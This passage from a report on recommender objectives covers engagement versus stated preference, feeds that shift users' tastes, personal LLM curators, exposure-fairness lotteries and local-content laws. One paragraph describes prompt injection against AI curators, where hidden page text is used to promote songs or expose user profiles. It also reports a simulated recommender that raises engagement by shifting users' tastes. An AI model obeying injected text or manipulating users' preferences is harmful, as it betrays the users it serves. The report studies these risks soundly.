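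| Starting point (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer (*q* = 0.93, *p* = 0) | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the user, who then abruptly quits.

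Moreish content isn't always bad, because content that is hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises to 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the user gets the most value from a visit at *p* = 0.5, when it lasts 11 items. The platform gets the longest visits at *p* ≈ 0.9, when they last almost 19 items and are again worth nothing to the user.

Changing who controls the ranking wouldn't solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plugin working only for the user would make the same mistake if it had only engagement data.

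The model shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective side is right. Someone who regrets an evening of comedy because they meant to read philosophy may have enjoyed the comedy more than they would have the philosophy. Real users may also be worse than those in the model at predicting how long they will stay, and so could keep returning to an app that makes them worse off.

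### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) tested whether an engagement-based feed shows people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

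The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD). On a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would put the average tweet chosen by the algorithm above 68% of the chronological ones.

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
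| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm greatly increased how much people read but barely improved how much they wanted the average tweet. Its choices of political tweets were worse than no ranking. People may still have gained overall by reading more tweets of about the same value, but that depends on what else they would have done with the time, which the audit didn't measure.

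Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent", −1 for "no") and kept the ten with the highest scores. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the opponents remained about as common as before.

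This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side didn't rise. A platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit covered only what the algorithm selected at one point in time.

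### Surveys and long-term retention

Surveys like the one in the audit can cover only a small fraction of what people see, so platforms train models to predict how people would answer about the rest. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used such surveys. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. Assuming predictions and answers follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would correctly pick which of two posts a person would rate higher about 56% of the time. Sparse data also make a recommender rely on average appeal, so replacing engagement data with sparser survey data could increase popularity bias.

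Another option is to measure whether people keep coming back over months, which can reveal regret that doesn't show up in clicks. YouTube once lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Tests of new features usually run for only one or two weeks, so they would have been misleading in both cases.

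Retention is slow to measure, and it can't show which of the thousands of works a person saw made them stay or leave. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people return whenever a visit is worth anything, so retention can't distinguish a visit worth 1 from one worth 7. People may also stay on a platform they dislike because their friends are there.

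### Instructions and inferred values

People can also tell a curator what they want, but they often leave out much of what matters to them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the articulation gap. For example, someone who asks for "funny posts" may not consider how much sarcasm they can stand until they see the result.

Popowski and colleagues tried to close the gap with an interview. First, 400 people wrote descriptions of Bluesky feeds they would like. A language model then interviewed a random half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of posts that would help or spoil it. The other half received similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone. A language model built feeds of real posts from the descriptions. The interview helped, though only 48% of those interviewed preferred the new feed, while 29% preferred the original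 and 23% were neutral. Among those who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly.

A language model could instead infer a person's values from conversations and past choices, and write them down for the person to correct. This takes the person less effort than writing instructions. But values inferred from behaviour have the same weakness as engagement, since someone who reads angry posts every night may appear to value anger. When the model has little evidence, it may fall back on stereotypes about people of the same age or country. A written profile at least lets the person see such mistakes, if they read it.

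### Curators that change people's tastes

All of these measures compare recommendations with what a person wants, but recommendations can change what the person wants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed in a simulation that a curator maximising engagement over a long period could benefit from moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

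The simulated users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the curator to show them. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next item and another to maximise engagement over the whole period. They trained a third to do well by three standards at once: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the value of the items users chose, by each standard.

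| Recommender's goal | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three standards, long-term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement, but its users got nothing of value, judged by their original tastes. A survey at the end would still have found them satisfied. The third recommender mostly avoided this problem, but its engagement was 30% lower. It also worked when the researchers trained it on a user model learned only from users' choices, as a real platform would have to do.

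Rewarding curators for retention discourages clickbait by giving them a longer horizon, but these results suggest that the longer horizon also gives them more to gain from changing people's tastes.

The simulation can't show how common such changes are in reality, because Carroll and colleagues designed it so that the recommender would benefit from shifting tastes, and real tastes also depend on friends, school and much else. But Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X shows that a ranking can have lasting effects, since people kept following accounts they had found through it.

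Deciding which changes in taste are bad is also hard. People often come to love music they disliked at first, and a curator that penalises every departure from their original tastes would hold them back. Random recommendations are a questionable standard too, since nobody would choose to develop their taste that way. Asking people in advance how they would like their tastes to change might work better, though someone who doesn't yet love opera can't know what loving it would be like.

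### Personal AI curators

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each person their own curator. A language-model agent would learn what its user wants by talking with them, search many sites for suitable material and rank it. It would need a record of what it had already shown the user and a profile of their preferences that they could inspect and correct. The user could ask why something appeared and overrule the answer. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians".

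The case for independent curators rests on the claim that a language model can learn what a work is like by reading it. A conventional recommender has to learn this from the behaviour of many people, which favours large platforms. With a language model, a small company or even a user's own device could run a good curator without collecting anyone's clicks.

The evidence on this claim is mixed. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which written preference profiles worked about as well as matrix factorisation. But in Lichtenberg and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 predicted what people watched far less accurately than a collaborative filter did. Newer models should understand films and people better, but other people's reactions to a film still contain information that the film itself doesn't.

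Personal curators would also struggle to find candidates on their own. If a million people each had an agent that listened to all of the nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks Deezer receives in a day, the agents would process almost 90 billion tracks daily. In practice they would need a shared index, and whoever ran it would decide which works the agents could find. Lazar and colleagues reply that small local models could make a rough first selection, and that an index would have less power than today's platforms because it wouldn't have to perform their other functions.

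AI curators are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a language model mistakes hidden text on a web page for instructions. Someone who makes generated songs could use it to get them recommended, and a successful attack could expose the user's profile. Lazar and colleagues accept that no current system is immune, but don't think the danger is clearly worse than the manipulation people already face.

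Whether an agent serves its user's interests also depends on who supplies it. If the supplier earns commissions from music services, the agent has the same conflict of interest as a platform, and it has more information about the user than a platform does.

### Feeds that take requests in words

Large platforms have added some of this control to their own feeds. *Social media's next evolution* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that Threads, Meta's text-based social network, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026, which let users request changes to their feeds in public posts. "Your Algo", added in June, accepts requests privately, and each lasts one, three or seven days, according to Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Instagram launched a similar tool for its short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June. Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt that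 lets users add or remove interests, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). By November, YouTube was rolling out a "Custom Feed" that users shape with written prompts, according to the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026).

Asking a large language model to judge every candidate for every user would be slow. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a faster method. A large model first judges whether people with various requests would like various items, and a smaller model learns to imitate those judgments so that it can handle new requests in real time. In *PILOT* (2025), the language model only translates a request into rules, such as topics to show more often. Users must approve each rule, which lets them see how the system understood their request, and they can edit or undo it later.

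A user's request may change a feed's topic without changing its objective. Someone who asks for more baseball could get the baseball posts most likely to hold their attention, including the angriest arguments. Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) promotes the Save button as a way to fine-tune recommendations and cites increased watch time as a benefit. The increase may mean people found more of what they wanted, but watch time alone can't show that.

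MySky, a feed for Bluesky, also lets users change the objective, using sliders that DiResta and Kramer (2026) explain in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. Some sliders set how much of the feed comes from accounts the user follows and how much from popular posts. Others set the weight given to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post is.

Cunningham and colleagues report that people often make little use of feed controls, though the choices they do make agree well with surveys and measures of quality. That evidence predates most tools that take requests in words, which people may find more appealing than a menu of settings. MySky has more than 60,000 daily users, but this figure doesn't show how many have moved a slider. When requests expire within a week, users also have to renew them to keep them in effect.

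Controls could still help people who never use them. If a platform learned which posts people regret from the few who use the controls, it could improve the default feed for everyone. It would have to account for those few probably being unusual.

### Whether serving each user well prevents arbitrary concentration

A curator that matched each person's tastes perfectly would make attention somewhat less concentrated. Popular works would lose the recommendations they now get only because the system has too little data about the alternatives. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) pursue a version of this goal in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*. Their method uses each person's history to estimate how much they like popular or obscure works, then adjusts the recommender until its suggestions have a similar mix. In their experiments, this brought recommendations closer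 to users' habits without reducing accuracy.

However, matching the mix doesn't determine which works become hits. Someone who likes popular music will get whatever is popular, even if it became popular by luck. Their listening history also reflects what earlier curators showed them.

Meta's figures suggest that a personalised feed can spread attention widely. According to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, the 20 most-viewed web domains accounted for only about 0.3% of views in Facebook's US feed in early 2026, and different people seldom see the same content. But the domain figure is weak evidence of how views are divided among the people who post on Facebook, and even widely spread attention can go to arbitrary works.

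Personal curators that each serve only one person could make it harder to discover new works. Suppose trying an unknown song lowers a listener's enjoyment by 1 point, and there is a 1% chance that the song becomes a favourite, which adds 20 points. The expected gain is 0.2 points, less than the 1 point lost, so a curator working only for that listener shouldn't play it. If 100 other people with the same taste would also learn the result, the expected gain for the whole group is 20.2 points, far more than the 1 point lost. Curators would therefore need some way to share the burden of testing, such as taking turns.

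A curator could also satisfy everyone by making their tastes more alike. Carroll and colleagues' long-term recommender moved its users' tastes towards the same point, where the same few works would suit them all. Even if users' tastes don't change, personal agents built on the same language model may recommend the same works because they share its errors.

The most basic limit is that many works can be almost equally good for the same person. Suppose a song's value to a listener is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. About 10 songs in a catalogue of 1,000 are worth more than 99 points, compared with about 10,000 in a catalogue of a million. The listener loses less than a point whichever of those 10,000 the curator picks, so a tiny advantage in early data can determine the choice. If many listeners have similar tastes, they could all end up with the same song, and 9,999 others they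 would have liked almost as much would get no audience. The curator could rotate among these songs with almost no loss to listeners, but an objective based only on each listener's satisfaction doesn't reward it for doing so.

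## Fairness to creators and the public interest in what gets seen

A listener hardly cares which of 10,000 nearly equal songs a curator picks, but the choice determines which musicians have an audience. A ranking can therefore suit every user and still be unfair to creators. It can also fail to provide things the public needs, such as works that many people know in common.

### Small differences in merit, large differences in exposure

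Search engines and recommenders traditionally sort items by the probability that a user will find them relevant. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use the example of a hiring site to show how this can affect the people being ranked. If three men suit 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and three women suit 77%, 76% and 75%, sorting puts all the men above all the women.

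People pay less attention to lower positions. A common assumption is that position *j* gets exposure in proportion to 1/log₂(1 + *j*), which is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.36 for the sixth. On that assumption, the men's exposure averages 0.71 and the women's 0.39, which is 45% less (the paper gives 30%), although the women suit only 3 percentage points fewer employers.

Singh and Joachims propose that the curator should serve users as well as possible within limits on how unequally it divides exposure. No fixed order can treat two equal works equally, because one has to be above the other. The curator therefore chooses the probability that each work appears in each position, and draws a new order for each user. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the probabilities that serve users best within the limits.

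One possible limit is to give works exposure in proportion to their merit. If two songs worth 80 and 79 points compete for one slot, they get 50.3% and 49.7% of listeners, who lose half a point on average compared with always hearing the better song. Listeners lose much more in a large catalogue. If songs' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, listeners hear songs worth 67 points on average, while the best are worth almost 100.

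Position is also an imperfect measure of exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually distinctive items draw more attention than their position predicts. A creator with a striking cover image could therefore get more than a fair share of attention.

### A lottery weighted by the chance of being best

Curators rarely know for certain which work is better. Suppose two products have ten reviews each and average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars. Singh, Kempe and Joachims argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) that always putting the first product on top would be very unfair, because the evidence that it is better is so weak. Under their rule, a work's chance of getting the top slot equals its chance of being the best. Likewise, its chance of a place in the top ten equals its chance of being among the ten best, and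 the same holds for every other cutoff.

The curator can apply the rule with Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate of each work's quality and ranks the works by those estimates. The aim here is to treat makers fairly, whereas Google uses the same method to learn which new works are good.

For example, suppose song A has an expected quality of 61.8 and song B of 60, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points. A then has a 55% chance of being better. A fixed order puts A in the top slot for every listener, while the lottery puts A there for 55% of listeners and B for 45%. With the lottery, the expected quality of the song in that slot falls by 0.8 points, or 1.3%, from 61.8 to 0.55 × 61.8 + 0.45 × 60 = 61.0.

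| Chance that A is better | A's lead in expected quality | B's share of the top slot | Average loss to listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8 | 45% | 0.8 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 25% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 18.1 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 32.9 | 1% | 0.3 |

Listeners lose little from the lottery when the songs are close or when the evidence clearly favours one. A curator can reduce the loss further by guaranteeing each work only part of its fair share. If it guarantees half, B gets 22.5% of listeners in the first row and the loss falls to 0.4 points.

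The curator has to draw separately for each listener. If it drew once for everybody, one song would get the whole audience by luck, and cumulative advantage could make the lead last. With separate draws, exposure would split about 55 to 45 each time the process was repeated. A literary prize can't spread its reward this way because it has only one winner.

The lottery protects B only while the curator is uncertain. Once the curator knows that A is worth 80 points and B 79, A gets the slot every time, whereas proportional exposure would still divide it almost equally. B's maker could reasonably complain about getting no exposure because of a one-point difference, even though giving it all to A wouldn't be arbitrary.

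The lottery also ignores how much better one work might be than the others. A strange novel with a 1% chance of being a masterpiece gets at most a 1% chance of the top slot, however great the masterpiece would be. Singh and colleagues reply that a curator who especially values masterpieces should include that preference in its definition of merit.

### What fairness costs the audience

Singh and colleagues tested the lottery on film ratings. They estimated the quality of 40 films in a genre from a tenth of the available ratings, then compared the lottery with a fixed order. The lottery lowered a standard score for how well a ranking serves users by less than one percentage point, and by at most two under other settings. They note that the industry would consider a 2% drop substantial.

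They also ran a paper recommender for KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2020. Of the 461 attendees who used it, 248 got an order set by the lottery and 213 each got a fixed order. The lottery roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure, and the Gini coefficient of exposure fell from 0.330 to 0.300.

Both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations per person. People with the lottery read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, but bookmarked 92% more. All these differences could be due to chance, so the test was too small to rule out that the lottery left users substantially worse off.

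The conference had already selected the papers, which kept the worst work out of the lottery. A catalogue of untested generated works has not been screened this way. An example from Singh and colleagues can be adapted to music. Suppose an established song is worth 80 points. Among 1,000 new songs, one is worth 81 and the rest are worth nothing, but the curator can't tell which is which. The lottery never plays the established song because it is certainly not the best, so listeners get an average of 0.08 points.

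This loss would give the curator a strong reason to find the good song, because it would gain almost 81 points per listener by doing so. A curator that had been playing the established song would gain only 1. But listeners would bear the loss until the curator found the good song. The loss would be smaller with a guarantee of 5% of the fair share. The established song would keep 95% of listeners, and the average would be 76 points.

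### Mass uploading

A lottery can reward people for uploading more works, because each upload is another ticket. Suppose songs A and B are equally likely to be better, and B's maker uploads it nine times. If the curator draws a quality for each upload separately, B's maker gets the top slot 90% of the time instead of 50%.

The method of Singh and colleagues can prevent this when the curator recognises the copies, because it then draws a single quality for all nine and B's maker is back at 50%. But they drew each item's quality separately in both of their tests, and a song generator can produce variations that are hard to recognise as copies. Nine truly different songs also have a better chance of including the best one, so the lottery would reward volume even if the curator estimated every chance correctly.

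Creators could exploit uncertainty too. A musician whose songs have repeatedly failed has little chance of a high draw, but would be selected more often under a new name with no record.

One remedy is to give each maker one lottery ticket, however many works they upload. Suppose 1,000 musicians upload one song each, 100 people upload 90 generated songs each, and all 10,000 songs seem equally good. A lottery among songs gives the musicians 10% of the exposure, while a lottery among makers gives them 91%. Whether the curator counts songs or makers can therefore matter far more than the details of the lottery.

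Counting by maker works only if the curator can tell who the makers are, since otherwise a maker can get an extra chance of being selected by opening a second account. It also penalises someone who makes many good works. Like the caps at academic conferences, it encourages makers to choose their best work.

Another remedy is to charge for entry. If 100 guaranteed plays earn 33 cents, as in the earlier example, a $1 fee per song would make it unprofitable to upload songs that nobody wants. But the fee could also keep out musicians with little money, while a company with an advertising budget could easily afford it.

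A refundable deposit would be fairer. Suppose a service takes $10 per song and returns it if at least 5 of the first 100 listeners save the song. A musician whose songs pass 90% of the time loses $1 per song on average, while one whose songs pass 10% of the time loses $9. Poor musicians would still have to find the $10, and the service would have to detect fake saves.

### Whether makers of generated works have a claim

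These remedies assume that people who upload works have some claim to exposure. The philosopher Lazar (2023) defends such a claim in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Lazar argues that attention is the scarce resource when almost anyone can publish, and that dividing a scarce resource among moral equals is a matter of justice.

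Lazar adapts a principle that the political philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs. Under Lazar's version, people's chances of reaching an audience may depend on their talent and effort, but not on morally irrelevant factors, least of all those that result from injustice. An advantage from early luck in a ranking looks hard to justify by this standard, since it reflects neither talent nor effort.

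Lazar goes further and argues that everyone has at least an initial right to some appropriate audience, which they can forfeit by what they say. Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, who also write about online public debate, support a fair opportunity for expression but deny that it includes a right to have others listen.

On Lazar's account, the claim to be heard belongs to a person, not a work. Someone who spends weeks directing a song generator to express their grief seems to have much the same claim as a songwriter. Someone who uploads 1,000 tracks without listening to them has a commercial interest, but it's hard to see who would be ignored if nobody played them. The argument also supports counting makers rather than works, because uploading more doesn't strengthen a person's claim.

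In practice, a curator can't see how much thought went into a song, and a detector for generated sound doesn't measure that. Banning all generated works would exclude some people who have something to say, while treating every upload alike would let a few people with generators take most of the exposure.

Others start from the audience. Grimmelmann (2019) argues in *Listeners' Choices* that American free-speech law consistently honours listeners' choices about what to hear. If a curator followed the same principle, it would recommend generated songs to people who want them and not to people who filter them out.

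When listeners would be equally happy with either of two songs, their choices can't settle which one gets a slot. The curator can then respect makers' claims with almost no loss to the audience. The conflict between makers and listeners is sharper when one song is clearly better. Lazar gives neither side automatic priority, and accepts less equal opportunity for speakers if audiences gain enough.

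### Variety and works in common

A varied list isn't necessarily fair. Singh and Joachims point out that variety in a ranking traditionally serves the user, who gains little from ten similar results. If a curator showed everyone the same folk song, jazz song and metal song, the list would be varied, but every other folk singer would get no attention.

Variety across a whole society also conflicts with having works in common. If each person picks one work, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the probability that two people chosen at random have picked the same one. In a market with an index of 0.325, two people have about a 33% chance of having a song in common. Lowering the index lowers that chance by the same amount.

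The conflict is milder when people have time for several works. Suppose everyone in a large town reads ten books a year, one that the whole town reads and nine they choose themselves. Any two people then have a book to discuss, yet the shared book accounts for only 10% of the town's reading, and the index can be as low as 0.01. The town could also choose a different author every year.

In Adler's theory, people benefit from having an artist in common even if the artist is no better than others. The public interest in shared works can therefore justify some arbitrary concentration of attention. A lottery could at least give every good enough author the same chance of being the town's choice, instead of favouring one who bought an early lead.

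Shared attention matters more for news and politics than for songs. Lazar argues that people can hold a government or a large company to account only if many of them notice the same thing and know that others have noticed it too. A feed that gave each person a different set of worthy stories could make this harder, even if every reader were satisfied.

### Agreement across divided groups

A curator can also favour works that people on different sides of a division approve of. Suppose 70% of an audience belongs to one group and 30% to another.

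| Post | Approval in larger group | Approval in smaller group | Average approval | Lowest approval in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the smaller group | 90% | 10% | 66% | 10% |
| Proposal with broad appeal | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The attack ranks first by average approval, but the proposal ranks first by the lowest approval in either group. Stray and colleagues tested a ranking that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, but the small improvement they found in people's attitudes is a combined result for all five rankings they tested.

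Ranking by agreement has drawbacks. An accurate report that embarrasses one group may rank below a bland post that nobody minds. A novel about a minority's experience may mean a great deal to a few readers and little to everyone else. People could also create accounts posing as members of the other group and use them to approve their own side's posts.

Lazar's theory supports both sides of this conflict. Platforms should, on his account, encourage tolerance and trust between people who disagree, which favours posts with broad appeal. They should also help disadvantaged groups find each other, which requires showing posts that may interest nobody else. A curator could reserve some slots for each purpose, but somebody would have to decide how many each gets.

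To consider who has the right to make such decisions, Lazar imagines an advanced AI system that governs all public communication and divides attention fairly. Good results alone wouldn't give the system the right to govern. People reasonably disagree about what deserves attention, and Lazar argues that they should be able to decide together. A company's terms of service don't let them do this, because the company's choices also affect people who never agreed to the terms.

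### Laws that promote local works

Some governments already set part of a curator's objective. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 requires streaming services to "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes*. Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2026), set out a framework for this in May 2026 and expects audiences to come across Canadian works even when they aren't looking for them.

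The CRTC chose to negotiate commitments with each service instead of imposing one quota. For example, a service could put Canadian songs in its general playlists, not only in Canadian ones, and count how often people see and click on them. The regulator explained that there is no widely accepted way to measure how visible works are, and that services don't all use the legal definition of a Canadian work.

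The dispute over the rules helped end trade talks with the United States, but the regulator is going ahead with them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026). DIMA, the music streaming services' trade association, argues in *Let Canadians Choose* (2026) that Canadians, not the regulator, should decide what music they discover. That argument is strongest for search, where listeners say what they want, and weaker for recommended playlists, where someone else has already made most of the choice.

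Canada also tried to make streaming services pay more for Canadian productions. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* that in June 2026 the government told the CRTC to drop a plan to triple the services' contributions and promised $600 million of public money instead. Such money helps people make works but doesn't ensure that anyone sees them. A rule about exposure addresses audience attention, which is the scarcer resource when works already outnumber audiences.

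Quebec's legislature unanimously passed a law in December 2025 that allows minimum shares of French-language content on services such as Netflix and Spotify (BNN Bloomberg, *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content*, 2025). The law also covers smart television makers and leaves important details to later regulations (Blakes, *Bill 109 Passes*). The original bill proposed adding a right to discover French-language works to Quebec's human rights charter (*Québec introduces Bill 109 on discoverability of French-language content on digital platforms*).

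The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires video-on-demand services to ensure that European works make up at least 30% of their catalogues, and to give those works prominence. The catalogue share is a weak target because a service can meet it without changing what people watch. A service with 7,000 titles, 1,400 of them European, could reach 30% by adding 1,000 cheap European titles that nobody watches. The prominence requirement bears more directly on what people see, but compliance is harder to check.

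It is too early to know whether the Canadian and Quebec rules work. The CRTC plans its first review after three years of reporting, and services still have to measure how visible Canadian works are now. The Spotify studies suggest that prominent slots can greatly increase plays, so rules that change those slots should have some effect. They don't show whether listeners would come to like local music more or skip it.

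A quota also doesn't determine which local works benefit. If a service reserves three of ten slots for Canadian songs and shows everyone the same three, it creates a few Canadian stars without helping other Canadian musicians. Governments could also use a power to promote local culture to promote works that flatter them. Lazar warns that states are often the greatest threat to just communication.

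### Objectives compared

A curator can combine several objectives, for example by filling most slots by considered preference and the rest by lottery. No experiment has compared all the objectives in the table, so its last column is a judgement based on the evidence about each objective.

| Objective | What it measures | Who gains | How people can game it | Likely effect on arbitrary concentration |
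|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Past plays or sales | Makers with an early lead | Fake plays | Raises it strongly |
| Engagement | Predicted clicks, plays and watch time | Platforms and makers of gripping works | Clickbait, bots | Raises it where data are sparse |
| Considered preference | Survey answers, requests, later regret | Users | Fake or coached answers | Lowers it slightly, but leaves near-ties to luck |
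| Exploration | What a trial would reveal about a work | Unknown makers and later audiences | Mass uploading | Lowers it if trials are long enough |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | Estimated quality | Makers of middling works | Inflated quality scores, mass uploading | Lowers it strongly, at a high cost to audiences |
| Fair lottery | Chance that a work is the best | Makers of promising but uncertain works | Mass uploading, new names | Lowers it while quality is uncertain |
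| Diversity | Differences among the works shown | Makers and fans of unusual works | Superficial variations, false genre labels | Lowers it between styles, but not within them |
| Works in common | Overlap between people's choices | People who want to share works, and the chosen makers | Buying an early lead | Raises it, unless the choice rotates |
| Agreement across groups | Approval in every group | Divided audiences and makers with broad appeal | Accounts that pose as the other side | Changes which works qualify, but not luck among them |
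| Lazar's fair opportunity | Whether irrelevant factors limit who is heard | Disadvantaged makers and audiences | False claims about identity | Lowers it if early luck counts as irrelevant |
| Local works | Share of slots or of the catalogue | Local makers and speakers of smaller languages | Cheap works that meet the legal definition | Moves exposure to local works, but leaves luck among them |
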